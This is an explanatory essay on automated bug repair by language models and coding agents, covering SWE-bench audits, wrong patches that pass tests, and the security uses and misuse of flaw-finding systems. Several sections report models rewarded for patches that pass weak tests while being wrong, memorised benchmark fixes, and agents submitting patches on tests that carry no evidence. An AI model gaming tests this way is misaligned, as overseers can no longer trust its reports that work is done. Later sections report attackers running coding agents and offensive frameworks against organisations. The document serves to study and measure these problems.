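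Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as bugs paired with human-written fixes. Developers can adjust all the weights or, with less computation, train a small set of additional ones, as Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*. In both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate existing text.

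Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples to imitate. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For bug fixing, the reward is usually 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model is learning to repair the averaging function, and the only tests are the empty list and the list 2, 4. Before training, 30% of its patches correctly check for an empty list, 10% return 3 for every non-empty list, and 60% fail a test. The first two kinds of patch both earn a reward of 1. If training eliminates the failing patches and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, the model writes the correct patch 75% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. Training has then raised its pass rate from 40% to 100%, but it has also made the model two and a half times as likely to write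 that wrong patch.

Prophet learned from human patches without running tests, so a weak test could let a wrong patch through for one bug but did not change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for passing the tests, even if its patch is wrong in ways they don't check. A weak test therefore changes the weights, and the model can carry the resulting habits over to other bugs.

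Weak tests are common in the training data. The data company Snowflake audited three public collections of training tasks and reports in *Arctic-SWE* that nearly a third of the tasks have tests that accept a wrong patch. Removing those tasks or strengthening their tests improved models' accuracy on tasks they had not trained on. Snowflake's training method alone raised a small model with about four billion weights from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the curated tasks brought it to 65.0%.

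A lenient scaffold can cause a similar problem. Agents have to write commands in a set format, but many scaffolds repair malformed commands and run them. If the attempt succeeds, training rewards the malformed command too. Snowflake put 13 deliberately malformed commands through the training code of four public systems, and most ran. In one of its own experiments, the success rate climbed to about 75% and later began to collapse as formatting problems appeared. The collapse stopped once the training program checked the exact text the model had written.

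### SWE-bench and the benchmarks that replaced it

SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the standard benchmark for this kind of work. According to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), it contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, 850 of them from Django. Each problem is an issue that the project's developers have since resolved. The system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks for regressions. Lin and colleagues report that the best system in the original study solved 1.96% of the problems.

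Some SWE-bench problems were unfair because, for example, the description left out something the tests required. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. In August 2024 it released 500 that passed review under the name SWE-bench Verified. Model developers soon reported their scores on it in most of their announcements.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct patches. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a patch that solved the problem under any other name would fail.

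The other reason was contamination, meaning the models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. Given only the ID of a Django problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the developers' fix, down to the line numbers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce a fix or the exact details of a problem in at least some cases.

Later scores are consistent with this. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A system that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% by June 2026, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026). It must therefore have solved at least about 60 of the flawed problems. A capable model can sometimes guess a missing name from a project's conventions, but exposure to the published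 fixes probably explains a good part of the result.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, some let incomplete fixes pass, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of its tasks.

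Some researchers still use both benchmarks, including Snowflake for its small models. But neither appears in the comparison table on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model that the company announced on 9 November 2026, as Online Tech Tips reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The table uses two newer coding benchmarks:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
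|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% (medium effort) | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, resembles SWE-bench in using one issue, one project and hidden tests, but graders also check the quality of the code, according to a description of the first version by Digital Applied (2026). FrontierSWE sets much longer tasks. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, worked productively on many of them for close to 20 hours, according to its makers on Backlist. Scores on these benchmarks are lower than the last ones on SWE-bench Verified because the tasks are harder and the grading differs, so they are not evidence that models have become worse.

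Companies have also begun testing agents on private code, which the models are much less likely to have seen. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of attempts on the benchmark in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), although it has only ten tasks. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a benchmark of 65 changes that the company's engineers had made, in which agents' attempts are graded by the tests that came with those changes. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three tries. Attempts at Java-only changes passed 80% of the time, compared with 55% for changes that spanned Java and C++.

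### Where the repairs go wrong

Cai and colleagues studied why models fail to fix bugs, which benchmark scores don't explain. They tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on 832 bugs from Defects4J. The models had no tools and gave one answer per request, so the study measured their performance outside an agent's loop. But the researchers gave them the functions that the developers had changed, an advantage most agents don't have.

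Given only those functions, the models produced patches that passed the tests for 21.0% to 26.3% of the bugs. They did best when the researchers also showed them the failing tests and asked them to predict which lines would run. GPT-5's patches then passed for 55.9% of the bugs, DeepSeek-R1's for 48.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 37.0%. The extra information probably accounts for much of the gain, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of making the models reason about the code.

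Two of the researchers then compared 812 of the repairs with the developers' patches and judged 72.7% faulty, including some that had passed every test. A bug with many tests could enter the sample several times, and some requests may not have included a failing test, so 72.7% isn't the share of bugs that the models failed to fix.

Of the 590 faulty repairs, 45.9% changed a part of the code that did not cause the bug, even though the models had the right functions. Another 18.5% changed relevant code but took the wrong approach. About 15% did not compile, often because they called something that did not exist, and about 9% made only some of the necessary changes. A coding agent would catch most of the compilation errors by running the code. This helps less when the repair is in the wrong place, because the agent learns that a test failed but not where the cause is.

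The study also raises doubts about the scripts that agents write to reproduce bugs. Cai and colleagues asked the models for new tests that would fail on the buggy program and pass on the developers' fixed version. Only 48.4% of GPT-5's tests did both, and the other two models did worse. A model that misunderstands a bug can write a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes, and an agent that relied on that test would stop too early.

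Newer models also have trouble with bugs whose causes lie far from their symptoms. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that the technology publication VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a program of about 8,400 lines and gave agents three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in nine, and two cheaper models in five and four. All four models fixed the simplest bug every time because its cause and symptom were in the same part of the code. None fixed the hardest one, in which two separate faults masked each other.

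## How often a patch that passes its tests is wrong

Suppose a repair system can generate 21 patches for a bug that pass every test, and only one of them is correct. If the system tries its candidates in random order and keeps the first that passes, it has a 1 in 21 chance of keeping the correct one, a little under 5%. Candidates that fail a test don't affect this, because the system discards them. With c correct patches and w wrong ones that pass, the chance of keeping a correct patch is c / (c + w).

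A larger search space can therefore give worse results, as it did for Prophet. Suppose a small space contains a correct patch for four bugs out of ten, along with three wrong patches that pass the tests for each of those four. A system that picks at random among the passing patches will fix 4 × 1/4 = 1 bug correctly on average. If a larger space contains a correct patch for six of the bugs, but also 11 wrong patches that pass for each, the average falls to 6 × 1/12 = 0.5.

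Ranking the candidates makes choosing the correct patch more likely, but the ranking has to be very accurate. If it puts the correct patch ahead of any given wrong one 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the correct patch comes first 82% of the time among 20 wrong ones, but only 13% of the time among 200.

This arithmetic needs a count of the wrong patches that pass, which the original tests can't supply. Researchers have used extra tests, the developers' own fixes and human readers to find wrong patches, and the count depends a good deal on the method.

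### Patches that delete the feature

Qi and colleagues re-examined the published patches of GenProg, AE and RSRepair, a random-search relative of GenProg. Most of the patches did not pass the tests used to approve them, and had been accepted because the programs that ran those tests contained errors. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the PHP bugs, the patched interpreter was also used to check its own test results, so a patch that broke the interpreter could affect whether it was accepted.

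The great majority of the patches that passed were wrong, and each amounted to a single edit that deletes functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only delete functionality. In the Prophet experiments, Kali fixed as many bugs as AE and more than GenProg.

Deleting code can pass the tests because the test that exposes a bug usually exercises one feature. If no other test uses that feature, removing it ends the failure and breaks nothing the suite checks. Long and Rinard list new security holes, memory leaks and the loss of core features among the effects of such patches. Kali is also a useful baseline, since there is little evidence that a system can repair anything if it finds passing patches for no more bugs than Kali does.

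Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured test overfitting more directly. They gave repair systems small student programs and one set of tests, then ran the finished patches on a second, independent set. Wu and colleagues report that systems given stronger tests produced patches that did better on the second set, and that trimming the patches to a minimum did not eliminate the overfitting. Held-out tests like these give only a lower limit on the share of wrong patches, since they miss some inputs too.

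Long and Rinard counted the patches in Prophet's search space at each of its 16 sizes and never found more than four correct patches for any bug. For PHP, which has a large test suite, typically tens of wrong patches passed for each correct one, so the opening example of 20 to one is about right for a well-tested program. For the other programs, the ratio was in the hundreds, up to a thousand to one. At 500 to one, checking the passing patches in random order would find the correct one first about 0.2% of the time.

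Long and Rinard concluded that repair systems need information from outside the test suite. Their example is ClearView, an older system for fixing security bugs. It learns rules that hold while a program runs normally and uses them to choose patches. ClearView repaired nine of ten bugs after trying at most three candidate patches for each.

### Coding agents on SWE-bench

Language models' passing patches are right much more often than GenProg's, as one would expect given how much outside information the models draw on from the bug report and the code they trained on. A substantial minority of these patches are still wrong.

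Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands that had passed SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One CodeStory patch changed how Django writes session data in an old format, and the existing function for reading that format could no longer read it.

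They also wrote a tool called PatchDiff to look for mistakes that the developers' tests miss. It finds up to ten functions that reach the patched code and are called directly by developers' tests. For each function, it shows GPT-4o mini the agent's patch and the developers' patch, and asks for a test that passes under one and fails under the other. PatchDiff then reruns each test 20 times under each patch and discards any with unstable results. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

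A difference in behaviour is not necessarily a mistake, so Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with a certain option switched off, it also rejected ordinary points. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever the option is off, which lets ordinary points through but also removes the protection against imaginary ones, much as a patch from Kali would.

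If the 77 are typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' wider tests without PatchDiff detecting any difference. Together, that makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. If every undecided patch were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Both figures leave out mistakes that neither method caught.

Other researchers have strengthened the benchmark's tests and rerun old patches on them. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. One came from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to fit a curve when some data is missing, but the original test only covered rows where both values were missing. A patch from IBM's agent passed that test but raised an error when only one value was missing. The researchers also found mistakes in the code that reads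 the test logs, which sometimes read a line of commentary as a test name. Correcting this changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write tests for lines near the fix that the existing tests did not run. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The score of the leading system, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

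UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. So the measured rate of wrong patches depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are checked, and a low rate may only mean that the checking was weak.

### Tests that the model wrote itself

A newly reported bug usually has no test that exposes it, so agents write their own. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied how strongly passing such a test indicates that a patch is correct. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, one program had a model write a patch and another had the same model write a test, both from the bug report and the old code.

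Of the 229 Claude patches that passed Claude's own test, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) did.

When a patch and its test disagreed, the researchers let the model revise one or the other, up to 15 times. This gave each model 22 more patches that agreed with their tests, but most of these failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5% (64 of 251) for Claude and 35.9% (71 of 198) for GPT-4o.

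One of these revised patches was for Django's admin pages, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The patch converts the value to JSON and passes the model's test, which uses one simple value. To pass the hidden test, Django must also show a value that has no JSON form as it is, but the patch shows a blank placeholder.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the revision with less information to check whether the models were tailoring patches to the test. The table shows how many of the newly agreeing patches failed the hidden tests.

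| What the model saw while revising | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test, with extra details such as the suspect line | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| The extra details without the test | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 |
| Only that the test had not yet passed | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 |

Hiding the test made little difference to the failure rate, which suggests that tailoring patches to the test isn't the main cause, though the numbers are small. The revised tasks were ones where the first patch and test had disagreed, so they were probably harder, and a model that has misunderstood a bug can keep misunderstanding it even when the test is hidden. Revision still fixed a few bugs, and Claude's net gain was five of the 220 tasks it revised.

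Ahmed and colleagues also gave the models the hidden tests for the bug. Claude's patches then passed these tests on 223 tasks, but 13 of those patches broke something that had worked before. GPT-4o's patches passed on 194 tasks, and 22 of them broke something, so the rest of the program still needs testing even when there is a good test for the reported bug.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, studied a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, on 110 tasks. They recorded each test that the agent ran after it began editing, and reran it on the original buggy code. Of the 2,548 passing results they could compare, 46.0% carried no information about the bug, because the test also passed on the original code. An agent that repaired the averaging function and then tested it only on the list 2, 4 would get such a result. In 23.8% of the runs without any feedback, the agent submitted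 a patch with no better evidence than this.

Xu and Wu then tried telling the agent whenever its passing test also passed on the buggy code. Compared with a general reminder to think about the evidence, this cut the share of such submissions by 7.8 percentage points, but the agent did not fix detectably more bugs. An agent can evidently write a correct patch without testing it properly, so when its tests are poor, its report that they passed is little evidence that the patch is right or wrong.

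### Tests that reject good patches

Stricter tests catch more wrong patches, but they can also reject correct ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the source of the `get_annotation` example, covered 138 tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. One SymPy task came from a change that fixed three bugs in the same function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so a model could fix exactly what was described and still fail.

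OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, and overly strict tests are concentrated in such tasks. Wang and colleagues picked patches that had passed, and only such patches can reveal overly lenient tests. Neither sample can show how often the benchmark wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts patches overall. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for both problems. For 9.4% of the tasks, its human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the problem. The figure for its AI reviewers was 4.1%.

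The SWE-ABS tests had the same problem, because GPT-5 wrote them with access to the developers' patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required behaviour specific to that patch. They corrected these tests before reporting their results. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches is 1,683 (15.2%) instead of 2,184, so the corrected tests account for less than half of the rejections.

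Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One task asked for Django to pass a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, and the developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, and they fail when the password is a number. The original tests tried only text passwords, and the new tests reject all 25 patches. Whether the patches are wrong depends on whether Django should accept a number as a password. A careful programmer would probably convert it, but a project could just as reasonably require text.

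Tests can also fail a correct patch because of problems in the system that runs them. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, measured this using patches in which language models had reproduced the developers' fix word for word, which should always pass. On the Defects4J bugs for which both GPT-4 and a smaller repair model, RepairLLaMA, had produced such copies, an archive of test results recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the two models on these records would therefore underrate GPT-4. Still, most recorded failures in the archive are genuine. Nafis reran a random sample of the other failures, and 147 of the 152 that gave a result failed again.

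### Patches that nobody can label

A patch is correct if it does what the programmers intended, so it can look different from the developers' own fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, in which 45 differed in their text from the developers' versions and some changed a different part of the program.

The definition works less well when the programmers had no particular behavior in mind for an input. Most of the 51 undecided patches in Wang and colleagues' sample seem to be such cases. In one, saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib caused a crash, because the figure held a link to the window that displayed it and Python could not save the window. CodeStory's patch drops the link, so a reloaded figure isn't linked to a window. The developers' patch looks the window up again whenever the program needs it. The bug report covers only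 the crash, not what should happen after reloading.

Comparing a patch with the developers' version is a good way to find suspicious patches, as long as someone reads them afterwards. Wu and colleagues describe a test of this on 257 patches from Defects4J that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Automatically generated tests found 16 that behaved differently from the developers' version. On inspection, ten of the 16 were wrong. The other six were false alarms, some of them caused by invalid inputs or by quirks of the developers' own patches.

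Readers also disagree about which patches are correct. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements on each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%). If every patch were equally hard to judge and the reviewers worked independently, this would mean that each reviewer gave the more common answer about 91% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because some patches are easier to judge than others. But an error rate of about 9% for a single reader is close to the 11% of wrong patches that Wang and colleagues estimated. One person's labels are therefore a weak basis for estimating a figure that small, and labels from several independent readers are much better. In the study of 35 developers, the majority view matched the original researchers' labels for most groups of patches.

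None of the 35 developers maintained the programs, so even their unanimous verdicts were informed guesses about what the maintainers wanted. The natural way to settle an undecided patch is to ask the maintainers. Wang and colleagues recommend that repair tools detect vague requests and ask the user about them before writing a patch.

Patches that nobody has labelled correct or wrong also make it harder to compare repair systems. Suppose two systems perform equally on every bug but one, where each proposes a different unlabelled patch that passes the tests. More tests might show that one or both patches are wrong, but they cannot show that either is right. Nafis proves that if two systems would tie with every unlabelled patch counted as wrong, no amount of further testing can show which is better. Only evidence that some patch is correct can do that, such as a careful review or a proof that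 it behaves the same as the developers' fix. In his study, 34.7 hours of additional testing failed to settle one comparison. Rerunning the developers' fix settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some recorded failures were errors.

### Human patches and merged code

People also write patches that overfit. When Smith and colleagues ran their held-out tests on patches by novice programmers, some of the patches failed. A team that merges a colleague's patch only because the tests pass is therefore taking the same kind of risk as with a generated patch.

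This evidence does not show that the risks are equal. The programmers were novices working on small programs, so the results are weak evidence about professionals working on Django. SWE-bench cannot be used for this comparison either, because it treats the developers' patch as the right answer, which gives the humans a perfect score by definition. In a fair test, professionals and agents would repair the same new bugs from the same reports, and reviewers would judge the patches without knowing who wrote them.

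Company records allow a rougher comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the main code) at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company passed that target in April 2026, when the number was 2.31 times its early 2025 level. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

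The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. But after adjusting for size, pull requests with the AI label were as likely to be merged as others by the same author in the same month. In studies elsewhere that He and colleagues cite, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but reviewers accepted fewer of them.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, a developer was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, since people would presumably have noticed if a third of the merged code had been seriously broken.

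But the revert rate is a poor measure of smaller faults, because someone has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing another patch. Patches that go wrong only on unusual inputs, like the one for imaginary points in SymPy, may never be reverted. Growth in the number of pull requests also lowers the rate. If that number rises by 8% a month and faults take three months to surface, each month's reverts are divided by a total that has grown by 26% since the faulty changes went in, so the rate comes out about a fifth too low. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes.

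He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be repairs to older code that nobody previously had time for, or to faults that AI had recently introduced. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports and could not tell which.

Human review, one of the few checks that can catch a wrong patch that passes its tests, also declined over the same period. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the share of the company's pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% by April 2026. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

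## Misuse of machines that find and fix flaws

GenProg repaired a web server using a test that exposed the bug by sending the server a message with a negative length, which was itself a small attack. Most repair systems need a test that triggers the flaw, so a system that is good at fixing security flaws must also be good at triggering them or get the tests from someone who is.

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a bug that lets someone do what the programmers meant to prevent. To fix one, a repair system has to locate the faulty code, show that some input triggers the flaw, and change the code. An attacker also has to locate the flaw and trigger it. The attacker usually has to do more work to gain anything from it, since crashing a server doesn't give them control of it, but much of the difficult searching is the same.

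Patches can also help attackers. The server's patch adds a check on the length, so anyone who reads it learns that older copies lack the check. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes a report in which Google's threat researchers describe attackers using language models to study released patches and then target servers that are still unpatched.

A defender's patch has to fix the flaw and keep the program working. Lin and colleagues propose counting a repair as a success only if the same version of the code passes both the functional tests and the security checks. If 80% of a system's patches pass the functional tests and 80% pass the security checks, the share that pass both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. An attacker's tool doesn't have to keep the program working, and a failed attempt often has little consequence for the attacker.

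### Two contests for automatic defenders

In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for machines that find and fix flaws. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in a set of programs, patch its own copies, and prove that it could exploit the flaws in its opponents' copies. Machines lost points for patches that broke a program or slowed it down. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the contest and then came last against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference.

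DARPA's first contest treated attack and repair as one skill, but it used small programs written for the contest. Its second, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the results, describes the task as building fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. The organisers planted flaws in the code, and the systems could also find flaws that were already there.

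The final was in August 2025. The table combines figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and CyberScoop.

| Kind of flaw | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (63 in all) | 54 | 43 |
| Real, in C projects | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java projects | 12 | 11 |

The systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. Early reports from CyberScoop and others gave lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

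The real flaws are better evidence of how the systems would do in ordinary use, and the systems patched none of the six real C flaws. If they had an 80% chance of patching each one, as they did for the planted flaws they found, they would have failed on all six less than once in 10,000 tries. DARPA says the systems did about equally well in C and Java on the planted flaws, so either the real C flaws were harder to patch or the systems put less effort into them, but six flaws are too few to tell which.

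Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, said that finding a vulnerability may help a system patch it where other ways of generating code struggle. Triggering a flaw helps a defender's system by showing which part of the code matters and providing a test for the patch. However, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, three of the 11 patches for real Java flaws came without an input that proved the flaw.

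DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task was any item that scored, including a proof that a flaw exists or an assessment of someone else's bug report, as well as a repair. The seven teams spent about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws they patched gives roughly $8,300 each. This overstates the cost for a single team, because several teams often worked on the same flaw and some of the money was spent finding real flaws that had not been planted. The true cost of a repair probably lies between the two figures.

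DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source to give defenders an advantage, and four were available on the day of the results. But anyone can download the systems, including the parts that find flaws and prove they exist.

### Fixes for open-source software

After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source packages. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA also tracked how the teams dealt with the maintainers, who decide which changes go into each project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the programme ended in March 2026.

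Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people checked each patch before submission. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in 2026 to give selected companies access to its model Claude Mythos for security work. According to Blaze Media, the model reportedly found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities during its early preview.

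A laboratory can find thousands of flaws by running more copies of a model, but a fix only counts once a maintainer has accepted it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and someone who knows the project has to read each proposed patch, because perhaps one in ten or more patches that pass their tests are still wrong. At a rate of one in ten, about 100 of every 1,000 patches a laboratory sent out would be wrong, and some of those would leave the flaw open while everyone believed it was closed.

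### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations at once. The agent did about 80 to 90% of the work.

A year later such attacks were common enough for several governments to issue warnings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a language model directs a set of hacking tools. Developers built these frameworks for testing an organisation's own defences. The best known, Artex, is free to download, as are several of its rivals.

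Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI has seen attackers use Artex since at least August, and wider AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. In one October case involving the software company ConnectWise, the attackers went on to try logging in to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations, according to Blaze Media.

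None of the agencies has published a count of these attacks, and the FBI did not say which organizations the attackers had targeted. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US government networks, said only that it had responded to "numerous" incidents. These gaps make it hard to tell how much of the rise comes from attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

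The agencies do agree on what the tools changed. CISA says that the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change their methods or the vulnerabilities they target, as MeriTalk reports in *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that the attackers were guessing weak passwords and misusing poorly protected connections between programs, which organisations had put up with for years. They were not relying on new memory bugs or on known but unpatched flaws.

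The autumn's attacks show that attackers will quickly adopt tools built for defenders. They are weak evidence that machine-found flaws are dangerous, though, because most of the attacks did not need the skill that those tools share with automatic repair.

Stronger evidence on that skill comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls in every run they completed. The models had to find their own way in because the designers had not planted one. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought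 the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

### The case for each side

Defenders have some advantages. A company that writes software has the source code, while an attacker may have only the finished product. The company can also scan a program before releasing it, and a correct fix permanently removes a flaw from every copy that receives it.

Scanning a program before an attacker does could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the owner scans the program first and has a 95% chance of fixing each flaw, the attacker's chance of finding any falls to about 10%.

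But the owner fixes all 20 flaws only 36% of the time, and the attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. If agents are cheap enough for an attacker to keep searching until nothing is left to find, the attacker's chance rises back to 64%. The owner can keep searching too, with the same tools and often with better access. Over a long enough period this should favour the owner, as long as new code doesn't introduce flaws faster than the scans remove them.

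Defenders' access to source code is also less of an advantage than it looks. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, and most organisations run software that somebody else wrote. A hospital with a faulty device, for example, usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

Cheap agents also make small organisations more likely targets. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that a small organisation with unusual software used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. An agent can search that organisation's custom programs, forgotten web addresses and old code at low cost. The same agents could help small organisations check their own systems, but someone there has to run them and act on the results.

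David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The events of the autumn seem to support this. Present attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, as Martin notes, but attackers, unlike defenders, can accept a high failure rate.

### From discovery to installed patch

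The disagreement depends largely on how long it takes, after a flaw is discovered, for the people who run the software to install a patch. If that time is short, each discovery mostly helps defenders, whoever makes it, but if it is long, a publicized flaw lets attackers target the systems that are still unpatched.

Machines have made the first part of the wait very short. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted their patches in 45 minutes on average. But Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US health research agency that ran the contest with DARPA, said that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, against 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Forty-five minutes is less than a thousandth of 60 days, so writing patches even faster would hardly change the total. Nearly all of the time goes on review, release, testing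 and installation. (These are averages, and a few very old machines can raise an average a lot.)

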